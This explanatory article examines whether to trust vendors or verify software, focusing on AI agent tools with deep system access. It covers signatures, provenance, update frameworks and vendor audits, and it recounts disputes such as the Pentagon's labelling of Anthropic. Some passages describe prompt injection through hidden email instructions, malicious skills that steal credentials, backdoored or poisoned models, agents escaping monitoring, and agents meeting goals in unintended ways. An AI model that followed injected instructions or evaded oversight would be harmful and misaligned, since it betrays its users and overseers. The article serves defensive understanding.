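# Trusting a Software Vendor Versus Verifying Its Software: AI Agent Tools With Deep System Access

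## Trusting a vendor and verifying its software

Trusting a vendor and verifying its software are two ways to decide whether to run a program that someone else wrote. Trusting the vendor means relying on its reputation, its past conduct and what it stands to lose, while verifying means looking for evidence about the software itself. Almost every installation mixes the two, because few users can examine a large program themselves, and most of the evidence comes from someone they must also trust.

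The choice matters more when a program has wide powers, and AI agent tools need them. An agent tool is software in which an AI model chooses and carries out actions on a user's computer or accounts. In December 2026, OpenAI opened its personal agents, called dots, to ChatGPT Plus subscribers worldwide. OpenAI's *Bringing dots to more people in ChatGPT* lists jobs such as catching an unexpected rise in an internet bill and, once the user approves, starting a refund request for a television whose price has dropped. To do these jobs, an agent needs to see the user's bills and purchases.

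### Trusted and trustworthy

In ordinary speech "trusted" is praise, but in security engineering a trusted component is one whose failure can break the security policy, meaning the rules that the system exists to uphold. A trustworthy component is one that won't fail. Ross Anderson takes these definitions from the US National Security Agency (NSA) in *What Is Security Engineering?*, the opening chapter of his textbook *Security Engineering*. He describes an NSA employee who sells secret keys to a foreign diplomat as trusted but not trustworthy.

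A household that gives its cleaner a door key does the same thing on a small scale, making the cleaner a trusted component of the house's security. This is true whether the cleaner is honest or a thief, and even if the household has never thought about it. Whether the cleaner is trustworthy depends on other facts, and the household's opinion is only as good as its references and experience.

*Why Trust is Bad for Security* (Gollmann, 2006) traces this usage to the 1970s and 1980s, when "trusted" described everything a system's security depended on, and engineers reserved "trustworthy" for components that came with evidence that they could be relied on. Gollmann writes that trusted components "are those that can hurt you", and objects that programmers later began calling any code that runs with many privileges "trusted code", which listeners can easily take to mean that the code deserves those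 privileges.

*Engineering Trustworthy Secure Systems* (2022), from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), defines trust as a belief that an entity will meet expectations, which people can hold even when the entity does not merit it. An entity is trustworthy only when there is sufficient evidence for that belief. Anderson's definition is slightly different because it describes the component rather than what is known about it. NIST's definition is more usable for someone about to install a program, since nobody can inspect a program's future failures. It is also stricter, because even a flawless program does not count as trustworthy until somebody has shown good grounds for believing it will meet expectations.

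### Four claims about a program

Evidence has to be evidence for something. NIST's glossary entry *verification* defines the term as confirmation, through objective evidence, "that specified requirements have been fulfilled". The phrase "verified software" is therefore incomplete until someone adds which requirement, and a user who meets it can usefully ask which of four claims it refers to:

1. who published the software;
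2. whether the file is unaltered since publication;
3. whether the program came from the source code on show (source code being the text that programmers write, which a build process turns into the program that runs);
4. what the program does when it runs.

Digital signatures, cryptographic marks that only the holder of a particular key can make, address the first two. Provenance, a signed record of where, from what source and by what process a program was built, is relevant to the third. A user mostly cares about the fourth, which does not follow from the other three.

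*Security model and considerations*, published by PyPI, the main public repository for Python packages, uses the example of a package called sampleproject. The package carries a signed statement, or attestation, which proves that the file came unmodified from a particular code repository. PyPI leaves users to decide whether to trust the people who control that repository.

The clearest counterexample is a malicious vendor, who can sign its own program, deliver it intact and build it faithfully from malicious source code, so that the first three claims are all true. SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), an industry standard for provenance, cites the real case of SpySheriff, a malicious program offered as anti-spyware. SLSA has no remedy for this when the source is closed, and its threat list states that consumers "must establish some basis to trust the organizations" whose software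 they use.

A second gap lies between a claim and the evidence for it. On 11 May 2026, attackers published 84 malicious package files under the name of TanStack, which makes widely used components for web programs. The attackers had run their own code inside TanStack's automated release process and stolen the temporary credential the process used to identify itself. According to SLSA's *Mini Shai-Hulud* (2026), the resulting attestations, which are signed records of how the packages were built, were cryptographically valid and gave the correct repository and workflow. Checking them would have revealed nothing wrong. They accurately recorded which process had run, but the attackers' code was running inside it, and the packages were not what TanStack had meant to build.

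Evidence for the fourth claim differs in kind from evidence for the rest. A signature check gives a yes-or-no answer, whereas tests and inspections of a program's behaviour raise or lower confidence. NIST notes that observation can reveal that a system is insecure but cannot establish that an arbitrary system is secure. Tests and inspections work best for narrow claims, such as that a program sends nothing over the network. The claim that a program is safe means little until someone specifies what it is safe for and against whom.

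### Four ways a tool can harm its user

**The vendor is dishonest.** SpySheriff is one example, and agent tools have produced many smaller ones. Users extend these tools with skills, which are packages of written instructions, often with scripts, that an agent loads and follows. In *Exploring the Emerging Threats of the Agent Skill Ecosystem*, a study from the security company Snyk, Beurer-Kellner, Kudrinskii and colleagues (2026) scanned 3,984 skills and confirmed by hand that 76 were malicious. Their payloads stole credentials or installed backdoors (hidden behaviour that serves someone other than the user). The true number could be lower, because the team counted renamed copies separately, or higher, because it did not have time to review every skill that its scanner had flagged.

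**Someone compromises the vendor or the distributor.** An honest vendor's software may then differ from what the vendor intended. SLSA's catalogue of attacks includes SolarWinds, where an implant in the company's build system added malicious behaviour during each build, and Codecov, where attackers used leaked credentials to put a malicious file in the storage location from which customers downloaded. Provenance would have exposed the Codecov file, because it did not come from the expected build process. The same check would not have caught the SolarWinds implant, since that software did come from the company's own build system.

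**An honest vendor makes a mistake.** In the Snyk study, 5 of the 100 most used skills on the skills.sh marketplace handled passwords or access keys carelessly, though the scan found no sign of malice in any of them. AI models add a less familiar kind of mistake. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026) lists, alongside attacks and backdoors, the risk that a model nobody has tampered with will still act against the user's security, for instance by meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way its designers did not want. This fits the heading only loosely because, although nobody intended the harm, there may be no faulty line of code to find.

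An outsider can steer a legitimate tool, usually through prompt injection, which is text that the model reads as data but follows as an instruction. Anthropic's notice *Claude in Chrome is generally available* gives the example of a user who asks the agent to draft replies to emails, one of which contains a hidden instruction. The attacker needs only an email address, not access to the vendor, the distributor or the user's machine. Many otherwise harmless skills are exposed to this kind of attack. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues found that 17.7% of the skills on the marketplace ClawHub, and 9% of the top 100 on skills.sh, fetch content from third parties and pass it to the agent.

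Real incidents can involve more than one of these four problems. The TanStack attack began with a mistake, a badly configured workflow that ran strangers' code inside the trusted repository, and became a compromise. Still, it helps to ask which of the four a safeguard addresses. Checks on the publisher, the file and the build are aimed at compromise. Software can pass them all and still do damage because the vendor is dishonest or careless, or because a stranger sends a malicious email.

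### The parts of an agent tool

NIST describes an agent system as at least one generative AI model plus "scaffolding software" that gives the model tools for a range of discretionary actions. The more common name for that software is "harness", which Raschka uses in *Components of A Coding Agent* and Anthropic uses in the manual for Claude Code, its agent tool for programmers. The harness is an ordinary program that passes text to the model, carries out the action the model chooses, and passes back the result.

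Anthropic's *How Claude Code works* describes a typical request to fix failing tests. The model has the harness run the tests, reads the error output, searches for the relevant source files, reads them, edits them and runs the tests again. Each result goes back to the model before it chooses the next step. Without the harness, the model could only reply with text.

Add-ons are the remaining part, and they often come from someone other than the maker of the tool. They include plugins, skills and MCP servers, which are programs that offer functions to an agent through a common standard, the Model Context Protocol. Skills are the oddest of these from a security point of view. Badhe, Chung and Tiwari (2026), in *Agent Skill Security*, write a skill as a tuple S = (M, W, P, T, V):

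- M is the descriptive metadata, such as the name, description and usage examples;
- W is the workflow, the body of instructions that the agent will execute;
- P is the set of permissions the skill asks for;
- T is the list of tools it may use;
- V holds the version, the signatures and the dependencies on other packages.

In their model of the process, the agent picks a skill by looking at M and P, without seeing W. Claude Code works in a broadly similar way. The model sees short descriptions of the skills when a session starts, and a skill's full text loads only when the model uses that skill. A misleading description can therefore get a skill chosen before the model has read its instructions.

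A user who installs one agent tool may be relying on several makers, and a judgement about one does not apply to the others. For example, a carefully built harness will still carry out a bad choice by the model, and even an excellent model can follow instructions in a malicious skill.

### What deep system access means

A tool with deep system access can act through the same channels as its user. The broadest is the command line, a text interface for running programs, which can be used to install software, change settings, delete data or send files elsewhere. Anthropic says of Claude Code, "If you can do it from the command line, Claude can too." Claude Code can also access files in the folder where the user starts it, and files elsewhere with permission. But ordinary commands can read and copy any file the user can, so restricting the tool's file access does little unless the restriction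 also applies to commands.

According to Anthropic, Claude Code's browser extension shares the browser's login state and can reach any site where the user is already signed in. It pauses at a login page and asks the user to handle it, so the password prompt protects only accounts the user is signed out of.

Access to mail carries particular risks because other services send password-reset links there and anyone can put text into it. Stored credentials extend an agent's reach further. Dots can now sign in to websites through a password manager, according to Ortiz's *Dots opens up* (2026), and Plus subscribers in the United States can complete purchases inside ChatGPT if they approve them. A dot works on its own computer and across the apps that the user connects, according to OpenAI's *How we build safety, security, and privacy into dots* (2026). This separates the agent somewhat from the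 user's own disk, but does not by itself protect the connected accounts, which for many people hold more of value than the disk does.

An AI agent tool on the user's machine usually runs with the user's own rights. Monperrus (2026), in *Practical Agentic Software Supply Chain Security*, notes that a coding agent works under the developer's credentials and file permissions and may run dozens of commands for one task without anyone reviewing each one. Most desktop systems decide whether to allow a file deletion largely by checking which account requested it, so a deletion the agent chose looks the same as one the user typed. An agent tool with this kind of access is therefore a trusted component from the moment it is installed, whether or not the user trusts the vendor.

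NIST notes that organisations have begun to respond with familiar measures, including least privilege (giving a program only the access its task needs) and zero trust (judging each request on current evidence).

### Fixed instructions and chosen actions

Programs had wide system access before AI agents did. Backup programs read every file on a disk, and antivirus software has long run with higher rights than the user. But the instructions for what these programs do with their access are written before anyone runs them. A backup program that copies one folder to another disk each night will process different files over time, but the operations it can perform stay the same, and a patient examiner with the source code can work out what they are.

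An agent tool also has fixed instructions, in its harness, which determine what kinds of action are possible. The model chooses which actions to take, in what order and on which files, while the tool is running, and in Claude Code it bases each step on the result of the previous one. When someone asks an agent to free up disk space, neither that person nor the vendor has specified what to delete. The same unaltered program file can behave well one day and badly the next because a web page or an email changed in between. Badhe and colleagues see the same limit in skills, where the usual supply-chain checks can confirm that a package is intact but not how a model will interpret it.

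The difference is one of degree, since a web browser also runs code that its maker never saw. Browser makers handle this by restricting what that code can reach. For an agent tool, the fourth claim is likewise easier to support when it concerns a limit. An examiner can test the claim that an agent's process cannot write outside one folder without predicting the model's behavior, because the boundary is enforced. Reading the harness cannot confirm that the agent will delete only temporary files, since that depends on what the model does.

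## Judging the vendor

Most buyers judge a tool by looking into the company that makes it, without ever reading the code or testing the tool's limits. Large organisations have routine ways of doing this.

### How buyers assess a company

| Method | Who examines | What they examine | Bearing on a particular release |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questionnaire | The vendor answers, the buyer reads | The vendor's account of its own practices | Little |
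| SOC 2 report | An accounting firm that the vendor hires | Internal controls, on one date or over some months | Only the procedure for approving releases |
| ISO 27001 certificate | A certification body that the vendor hires | The company's system for managing information security | None |
| Contract | Lawyers for both sides | Who must report a breach, and who pays for it | Covers every release, but mostly after the harm |
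| Self-attestation | The vendor itself | Its own development practices | May name a product or version, but describes how the company works |

A questionnaire can have hundreds of questions, such as whether staff use multi-factor login and how quickly the company installs security updates. The accuracy of the answers depends on the person who fills them in, often someone in sales.

SOC 2 reports follow criteria from the American Institute of Certified Public Accountants. The vendor describes one of its systems, and an auditor checks the controls around it. A Type 1 report covers whether the controls are suitably designed on a given date, while a Type 2 report also covers whether they worked over a period, typically three to twelve months. The auditor might check that a second engineer approved each change in a sample of code changes, but does not assess whether the changes were good.

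ISO 27001 is an international standard for how an organisation identifies and manages risks to its information. Certificates last three years, with a shorter audit each year in between. The company decides which part of its business the certificate covers, so buyers should read the scope before relying on it.

Contracts can require a vendor to report breaches quickly or to allow the buyer's auditors to inspect it. They usually cap what the vendor owes, often at about a year's fees, which may be far less than the damage. Individual users cannot negotiate the standard terms they get, which disclaim most liability.

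None of these methods examines what an agent tool does when it runs. An excellent SOC 2 report can cover the servers that store a company's customer conversations, but it normally doesn't cover whether the model obeys instructions hidden in an email.

### The case for relying on the vendor

There is still a good argument for judging the company. Few buyers could examine an agent tool themselves, while its maker has the full source code and people who understand it. A well-known firm also has more to lose from a scandal than an unknown one, and customers know where to sue it.

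Software also needs repair for as long as people use it. When a researcher finds a security flaw, somebody has to write a fix and get it to every user, sometimes within days. A buyer can't do that by inspecting the program. Even a program that passes a thorough examination becomes less safe after it loses its maintainer, because people keep finding flaws that nobody fixes.

Reputation is the weaker part of this argument, because it disciplines a vendor only if customers notice failures and can leave. The security company CrowdStrike, whose faulty update crashed millions of Windows computers in July 2024, reported a customer retention rate of about 97% over the following months. Customers may have forgiven an honest mistake or found switching too much trouble. The argument also does not apply to the anonymous author of a skill, who can abandon one account and open another.

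### Whether the assessments predict breaches

The evidence is thin, and most of it concerns breaches of a company's own network rather than tampering with the software it sells.

Some evidence favours questionnaires. *Using Data to Prioritize Cybersecurity Investments*, a 2023 paper by the insurance broker Marsh McLennan, compared organisations' answers to the broker's security questionnaires with their insurance claims. Organisations that said they applied secure settings to their systems automatically were about six times less likely to have had an incident. This is a correlation, and careful companies probably do many other things well. The respondents also had a reason to be truthful that a vendor seeking a sale does not have, since a policyholder can lose its cover for giving a false answer.

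Measurements taken from outside a vendor may be a better guide to its security than the vendor's own answers. In *Cloudy with a Chance of Breach*, Liu, Sarabi and colleagues (2015) fed a statistical model 258 features that anyone can observe from the internet, including badly configured servers and malicious traffic coming from an organisation's addresses. The model flagged about 90% of the organisations that later had an incident and about 10% of those that didn't. But if 20 organisations in 1,000 have an incident in a year, it flags 18 of them along with 98 that have none, so about five out of six warnings are false.

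Neither study looked at SOC 2 or ISO 27001, and there is little published evidence that companies with these certificates have fewer breaches. A certificate mainly shows that a company is organised enough to pass the audit, though a buyer can reasonably treat a large vendor's lack of one as a warning.

### The US rule on self-attestation

For a little over three years, vendors selling software to the US government had to sign a self-attestation, a statement that they followed certain security practices. Crowell's *Software De-Simplified* links the self-attestation form to the 2020 attack on SolarWinds. In September 2022, the Office of Management and Budget (OMB), which sets rules for federal agencies, issued memorandum M-22-18, telling agencies to obtain a statement from each software producer that its development practices met NIST's guidance.

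In 2024, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency published a common form for software vendors to attest to their security practices. An executive signed it to confirm practices such as protecting the company's software build systems and keeping a channel for vulnerability reports. The form did not require supporting evidence, though an agency could ask for some. The signature carried weight because knowingly making a false statement to the government can be a crime.

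SolarWinds shows why a company's description of its own practices needs such backing. The Securities and Exchange Commission sued the company in 2023, alleging among other things that a security statement on its website misdescribed how it handled passwords and access. A judge let that part of the case proceed, but the commission dropped the suit in November 2025, so no court decided whether the statement was false.

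On 23 January 2026 OMB withdrew the requirement. Its replacement, M-26-05, *Adopting a Risk-based Approach to Software and Hardware Security* (Vought, 2026), holds each agency head ultimately responsible for the security of what runs on the agency's network. Mayer Brown's *OMB Rescinds Biden-Era Software Security Memoranda* (2026) quotes criticism in the memorandum that the old rules "prioritized compliance over genuine security investments" and neglected insecure hardware. According to Mondaq's *OMB Rescinds Biden Era Software Security Memoranda*, agencies must still keep inventories of their software and hardware and write their own policies for assuring both. They may keep using the common form.

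M-26-05 also calls the old process "unproven", which is fair, but whatever each agency replaces it with will also be unproven unless somebody measures the results. A capable agency can now ask for evidence that suits its risks, such as test results for the version it is buying. A small agency with few security staff may ask for less than before, and a vendor that sells to ten agencies may have to answer ten different sets of questions.

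### The European Union's duties on manufacturers

The European Union has moved towards more obligation. Its Cyber Resilience Act applies to most hardware and software sold in the EU that connects to a device or network, which includes an agent tool that users download. Services that run only on the web mostly fall outside it. The Act has been law since December 2024, but its duties start at different times:

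- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report any vulnerability that attackers are actively exploiting, and any severe security incident affecting a product. An early warning is due within 24 hours of learning of it and a fuller notice within 72 hours.
- From 11 December 2027, manufacturers must assess each product's security risks, ship it without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings, and provide security updates throughout a support period. That period is normally at least five years.

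Fines for breaking the main requirements can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

These duties apply to a product, so they are tied more closely to a particular release than a SOC 2 report is. For most products, though, the manufacturer assesses and declares its own compliance, and only certain more sensitive categories need an outside assessor. The buyer of an ordinary program therefore still relies on the vendor's word, although a regulator can demand the documents behind it.

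Under the EU's revised Product Liability Directive, people harmed by defective software that goes on sale after 9 December 2026 can claim compensation from its maker without proving negligence, and a licence agreement cannot exclude this right. The directive covers only certain kinds of harm, such as injury, property damage or the loss of files kept for personal use. A business whose agent deletes its customer records would have to rely on its contract with the vendor.

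### Kaspersky and exclusion by origin

A government can also forbid a vendor's software altogether. In June 2024 the US Commerce Department banned the Russian company Kaspersky from supplying antivirus and security software in the United States. New sales had to stop in July and updates in September.

Commerce's published reasons for the ban were that Russia's government could compel the company to cooperate, that antivirus software can read nearly everything on a computer, and that whoever controls its updates could install malicious code or withhold protection. Commerce did not base the ban on a finding that any release of the program was malicious.

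In 2017, the press reported that Kaspersky's software had picked up secret hacking tools from an NSA worker's home computer, and that the tools had reached Russian intelligence. Kaspersky agreed that its program had uploaded the files, as antivirus programs do with suspected malware, but said the company had deleted them and passed them to nobody. Outsiders have had little way to tell which account is right.

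Kaspersky objected that Commerce had acted on geopolitics and theoretical concerns without fully evaluating its products, which it had offered to let an independent party check. Britain had tried something similar with the Chinese equipment maker Huawei, through a centre that examined the company's code. But antivirus software changes many times a day, so a clean result today proves little about what the software might do if Moscow gave an order tomorrow. In September 2024, a Kaspersky update removed the company's software from many American customers' computers and installed another company's antivirus, surprising users who had missed or misunderstood the notice.

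### Chinese open-weight models

Another argument of this kind concerns AI models with downloadable weights, the numbers that determine a model's behaviour. On 20 November 2026 the Republican chairs of two US House committees published a report on American companies' use of such models from China. The report names Airbnb, DoorDash and the maker of the coding tool Cursor among the users, according to The Record's *US companies' use of Chinese open weight AI draws rebuke from House chairmen* (2026). The chairs call the trend a security risk and warn that removing the models later would take years. They want to bar the Chinese models from federal contract work and sensitive infrastructure, and to build up American open models.

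That warning is about dependence and would apply even to a model that behaved perfectly. In 2025, NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation tested the behaviour of models from the Chinese company DeepSeek. Agents based on DeepSeek's most secure model were on average twelve times as likely as those based on leading American models to follow malicious instructions that the testers had planted in their tasks. This is a serious weakness in an agent tool, but it is evidence of poor resistance to attack, not of a hidden function that serves the Chinese state. It is also not evidence about newer models from other Chinese companies.

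The chairs do acknowledge that companies choose these models because they are cheap, easy to customise and work well. A company can also run the weights on its own computers, cut off from the internet, where the maker cannot alter them, which removes one of the worries about Kaspersky's software. It can test the exact file it will use for as long as it likes. A company that uses the model through the maker's online service has none of these protections, but a rule that bans models by origin treats both uses the same.

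### Anthropic and the Pentagon

In March 2026 the Pentagon labelled Anthropic, an American company, a "supply chain risk". Defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's AI model, Claude, since 2024, and the Pentagon had been negotiating for a contract that allowed all lawful uses. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept two, on lethal autonomous warfare and on mass surveillance of Americans. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth then designated the company under two laws, and Anthropic challenged both designations in court.

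The Pentagon's case rested on a four-page memorandum by Under Secretary Emil Michael. He wrote that Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during a military operation, and that the model might contain hidden biases or backdoors. He also cited the company's conduct, including a time when one of its executives questioned a contractor about Claude's use in an operation.

Judge Rita Lin examined this evidence in the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). She found nothing in the government's record to explain by what technical means Anthropic could reach a deployed model. Anthropic had submitted evidence, which the government did not rebut, that it could not:

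- A model on the Pentagon's systems is static, and Anthropic cannot access it, alter it, shut it down or see what users type.
- Changing its behaviour means training a new model to replace it.
- The Pentagon and its cloud providers test each new model before anyone uses it in operations, and Anthropic does not run those tests.

The government then changed its argument, telling the court that its true concern was a future version of Claude that Anthropic might have poisoned, not real-time access. It conceded that Claude's technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Lin wrote that this left "trust" as the only factor unique to Anthropic.

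Using its usual methods, the Pentagon had already granted Anthropic a Top Secret facility clearance after 18 months of vetting and approved Claude for use at high levels of cloud security. Anthropic's restrictions were in force throughout. According to Lin, the Pentagon had identified no supply-chain risk until the contract dispute.

The government's best answer is that testing cannot establish what a model will do. At a hearing in July, its lawyers described AI models as "staggeringly enormous and opaque", according to Michigan Public's *Judge says Pentagon's measures against Anthropic were 'illegal and baseless'* (2026). If that is right, the buyer depends on the people who train the model, whatever the test results. The America First Policy Institute (AFPI), a think tank, adds that a vendor able to withhold or alter critical technology creates an operational risk even if it intends no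 sabotage. An AFPI senior fellow filed the only outside brief for the government in the other case.

On 27 August 2026 Lin ruled for Anthropic on nearly all its claims. The law at issue, section 3252, concerns an "adversary" who may sabotage or subvert a system. She read it as aimed at covert acts, not at an open disagreement over contract terms. She also found that the government had retaliated against the company for its public criticism.

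A month later the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court in Washington, reached the opposite result under a different law in *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* (2026). The Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 defines supply chain risk more broadly, covering the risk that any person may manipulate a product so as to deny its function. Two of the three judges held that this requires no bad motive. The question "turns on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it" (quoted in Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label*, 2026). When Anthropic argued that it had no back door, they replied that the company shapes Claude's behaviour whenever it trains a new version, and that the Pentagon cannot use one fixed version indefinitely. Judge Gregory Katsas wrote that the Pentagon "reasonably feared" a redesign that would stop Claude from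 performing tasks it considered authorised (Huamani, *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, 2026).

Judge Karen Henderson dissented. She argued that the law covers subversive and deceptive acts, and was not meant to apply to a contractor's "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" that the government dislikes. She warned that whoever replaced Anthropic would have to accept the Secretary's demands or risk the same label.

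The majority was right that a customer who wants newer models must keep relying on whoever trains them, because tests of one version do not show how the next will behave. But this is true of every supplier of AI models, and the Pentagon could test a new version and keep the old one if it disliked the result. The restrictions in the contract gave it a stronger reason to avoid Anthropic, and both sides agreed that it was free to choose a vendor that imposed none. A company deciding whether to install Claude learns little about the software from the label, because the government did not show either court a backdoor or a poisoned version.

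Lin's order has removed the section 3252 designation, though Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026) reported that the government was expected to appeal. The designation under the 2018 law remains in force, so the Pentagon can remove Claude from its systems and bar its use in defence work. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the Secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse's *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026) predicted that it would probably grant the request.

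### Evaluators inside the company

AI companies have begun to let outsiders examine more than an ordinary customer can. Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* on 15 October 2026 that six staff of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now have access much like that of Anthropic's own employees. It compared these staff to the examiners regulators station inside banks. Anthropic cannot veto METR's reports but can require narrow redactions. Its other evaluators have less access and more limited rights to publish.

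OpenAI followed in mid-November with *Our first phase of embedded assessments*, which covers METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. Each works within a scope agreed with OpenAI and publishes independently. OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask them to delay publication.

This kind of access can reveal problems that a questionnaire would miss. Before the November agreements, two researchers from METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety group, spent three weeks testing the system OpenAI uses to monitor its internal agents. In *Red-Teaming OpenAI's Internal Agent Monitoring Systems* (2026), METR reported several ways for an agent to escape monitoring. It also found that when the testing began, OpenAI was not monitoring its reinforcement learning runs, in which a model learns from rewards. If a customer had asked beforehand whether OpenAI monitored its agents, the company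 could truthfully have answered yes. OpenAI has since extended the monitoring to all such runs for its most capable models.

The right to redact can matter a good deal, even when the company calls it narrow. On 5 November METR published an assessment of how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's research. Anthropic had removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. That may well be a good reason, but readers cannot check it and have to rely on METR's judgement of material they cannot see. METR did use its independence to criticise Anthropic's August risk report for understating the acceleration.

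For someone choosing an agent tool, these arrangements are still mostly evidence about the company. The evaluators study how a developer trains, monitors and manages its most powerful models, so a favourable report would not establish that this week's release of a desktop agent handles a user's files safely. The arrangements are a better guide than a SOC 2 report to whether the developer's claims about itself are true, because the evaluators can publish what they find, subject to the redactions.

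## Checking the publisher and the file

A user who relies on a vendor still needs to know that the file they are about to run came from that vendor and that nobody altered it on the way. Cryptography can verify both, provided the user's program has the right key and performs the check. In two cases from autumn 2026, AI coding tools left out the check or made it optional.

### Hashes and signatures

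A cryptographic hash function turns a file of any size into a short string of fixed length, called the file's hash. The most common one, SHA-256, produces 256 bits, usually written as 64 hexadecimal digits (0 to 9 and a to f). The same file always gives the same hash. Nobody knows a practical way to make a second file with the same hash as a given one, and trying files at random would take around 2^256 attempts.

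Changing a single byte changes the whole hash. The SHA-256 hash of a file containing only the word "hello" begins with 2cf24dba, while the hash for "Hello" begins with 185f8db3.

A hash on its own is good for catching damaged downloads. It is much weaker against an attacker, because a vendor often prints the hash on the same web page as the download link, and someone who controls the page can replace both. A digital signature deals with this by using a pair of keys, a private key *sk* that the publisher keeps secret and a public key *pk* that anyone may have:

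1. The publisher hashes the file *m* to get *h* = H(*m*).
2. The publisher signs the hash with the private key, σ = Sign(*sk*, *h*), and releases the file together with the signature σ.
3. The user's program receives a file *m′*, which may or may not be the original, and computes *h′* = H(*m′*).
4. It runs Verify(*pk*, *h′*, σ) and installs the file only if the answer is yes.

The arithmetic fits on paper if the numbers are small. The first four digits of the hash of "hello", 2cf2, are 11,506 in decimal, and dividing that by 3,233 leaves a remainder of 1,807. Let this remainder stand in for *h*. In a miniature version of RSA, one of the standard signature schemes, the public key can be the pair (3233, 17) and the private key the number 2753. The publisher computes

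σ = 1807^2753 mod 3233 = 2346,

where "mod 3233" means keeping only the remainder after division by 3,233. The user's program takes the signature and computes

2346^17 mod 3233 = 1807,

which matches the hash of the file, so it accepts. If someone has changed the file to "Hello", the shortened hash becomes 3,006. The signature still gives 1,807, and the program rejects the file.

To sign the altered file, an attacker would need the private key, 2,753. Finding it takes seconds in this example, because 3,233 is 61 × 53 and the private key can be calculated from those two factors. Real RSA keys use numbers of more than 600 digits, which nobody knows how to factor in a practical amount of time.

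### What an attacker has to steal

An attacker who breaks into a download server can replace the file and its signature, but the new signature will pass the check only if the attacker has the private key. The makers of Stuxnet, the computer worm that damaged Iranian uranium centrifuges, signed parts of it with keys belonging to two Taiwanese hardware companies, Realtek and JMicron, so Windows treated those parts as the companies' own work.

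Many publishers now keep the private key in a hardware device that signs files without releasing the key. A thief can't copy the key, but an intruder who controls the publisher's release system may still be able to get the device to sign a malicious file. The TanStack attackers didn't need a long-lived key either, because the release process's temporary credential was enough.

Attackers can also forge a certificate when the mathematics behind it is weak, though this is rarer. The spying program Flame, which researchers discovered in 2012, carried a forged certificate that made it look like Microsoft's software. Its makers had exploited flaws in MD5, an old hash function, to construct two different inputs with the same hash.

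Attacking the user's side of the check can be easier than attacking the publisher. If attackers can get the user's program to accept their public key as the vendor's, any malicious file they sign will pass. Malicious files can also get through if the program skips the check or continues after it fails.

### Getting the right key

Sigasi, which makes chip-design software, warns in its notice *GPG Signing* that anyone can create a public key "under any name" and upload it to the public directories. The company publishes its key's fingerprint, a short hash of the key, so that customers can compare it with the fingerprint of the key they downloaded.

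MongoDB, a database company, signs its extension for VS Code, Microsoft's code editor, and gives users the commands to download its key and check the signature. The key comes from MongoDB's website and the extension from GitHub or Microsoft's marketplace, so an attacker would have to tamper with both sources. This is a good check for users who run the commands, but few will.

Windows and macOS use certificates to spare users most of this work. In a certificate, an organisation that the operating system already trusts vouches that a key belongs to a named publisher. The user then depends on that organisation to check identities properly.

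Another solution is pinning, which means fixing in advance the exact key or version that a program will accept. A pinned key is installed with the program, so the program never has to fetch it. This is simple and strong, but it makes changing keys awkward. Coder's VS Code extension, which downloads a separate command-line program, contained the public key for checking that program (Coder, 2026). When the key expired, the check failed for everyone using versions 1.10.0 to 1.12.0, and they could not download or update the program. Coder released a fixed extension on 23 January 2026. It suggested that users who could not update immediately turn off the signature check, and some of them probably forgot to turn it back on.

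An installer can also pin the hash of one particular file, so that it rejects anything except the exact file somebody recorded. Nixpkgs, a large collection of recipes for installing software, does this for Claude Code's VS Code extension. Hobusch, in *vscode-extensions.anthropic.claude-code*, describes how the check failed on some computers, although nothing was wrong with their files, because Microsoft's marketplace supplies a different file for each type of machine and the recipe held the hash of only one. Someone also has to record a new hash for every release, and the hash offers no protection if the file was already malicious when that person downloaded it.

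### Old files with valid signatures

A signature stays valid even after the publisher finds a security flaw in the file. Suppose version 1.4 of a program has a serious flaw and version 1.5 fixes it. In a rollback attack, an attacker who controls the download server offers version 1.4 again with its genuine signature, and an ordinary signature check passes. In a freeze attack, the attacker keeps sending an outdated list of releases, so the user's program never detects version 1.5.

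The Update Framework (TUF), an open specification that grew out of academic research on update systems, prevents both by dividing signing among four roles with different keys.

| Role | What it signs | Where the key usually is | What a thief can do with this key alone |
|---|---|---|---|
| Root | The list of valid keys for every role | Offline, shared among several people | Replace all the other keys, but only with enough of the root keys |
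| Targets | The hash and size of each file | Offline | Nothing, until the snapshot and timestamp roles list the new file |
| Snapshot | The current version number of each signed list of files | On the server | Nothing |
| Timestamp | Which snapshot is the latest, with an expiry date often only a day away | On the server | Keep users on old versions for a time |

The user's program starts with a pinned copy of the root list. To check for updates, it fetches the timestamp, then the snapshot and the list of files, and finally the file itself, checking each against the one before. It remembers the version numbers it has seen and refuses lower ones, which stops a rollback. If it cannot get a fresh timestamp before the old one expires, it reports an error. A freeze can therefore still keep the user from getting the update, but the user knows that something is wrong.

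The root role can require, say, three signatures from five people, so one stolen laptop is not enough to sign for it. Changing the root keys requires signatures from enough of both the old and the new keys, which avoids the kind of problem Coder had.

An intruder on a TUF server will usually get the snapshot and timestamp keys, because the server uses them constantly. To make users install a new malicious file, the intruder also needs the targets key. TUF cannot protect users if the holder of the targets key signs something malicious.

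### Sigstore's public log

Private keys are a nuisance to look after, and many volunteers who write open-source software never signed anything. Sigstore, a free signing service, lets developers sign files without keeping a private key. A developer logs in with an existing account, such as Google or GitHub. Sigstore then issues a certificate, valid for about ten minutes, that ties a newly made key to that account's identity. The developer's software signs the file, publishes the signature in a public log called Rekor, and deletes the private key. Sigstore's *JavaScript*, the manual for one of its software libraries, lists signing with a login identity and publishing to Rekor among the library's features.

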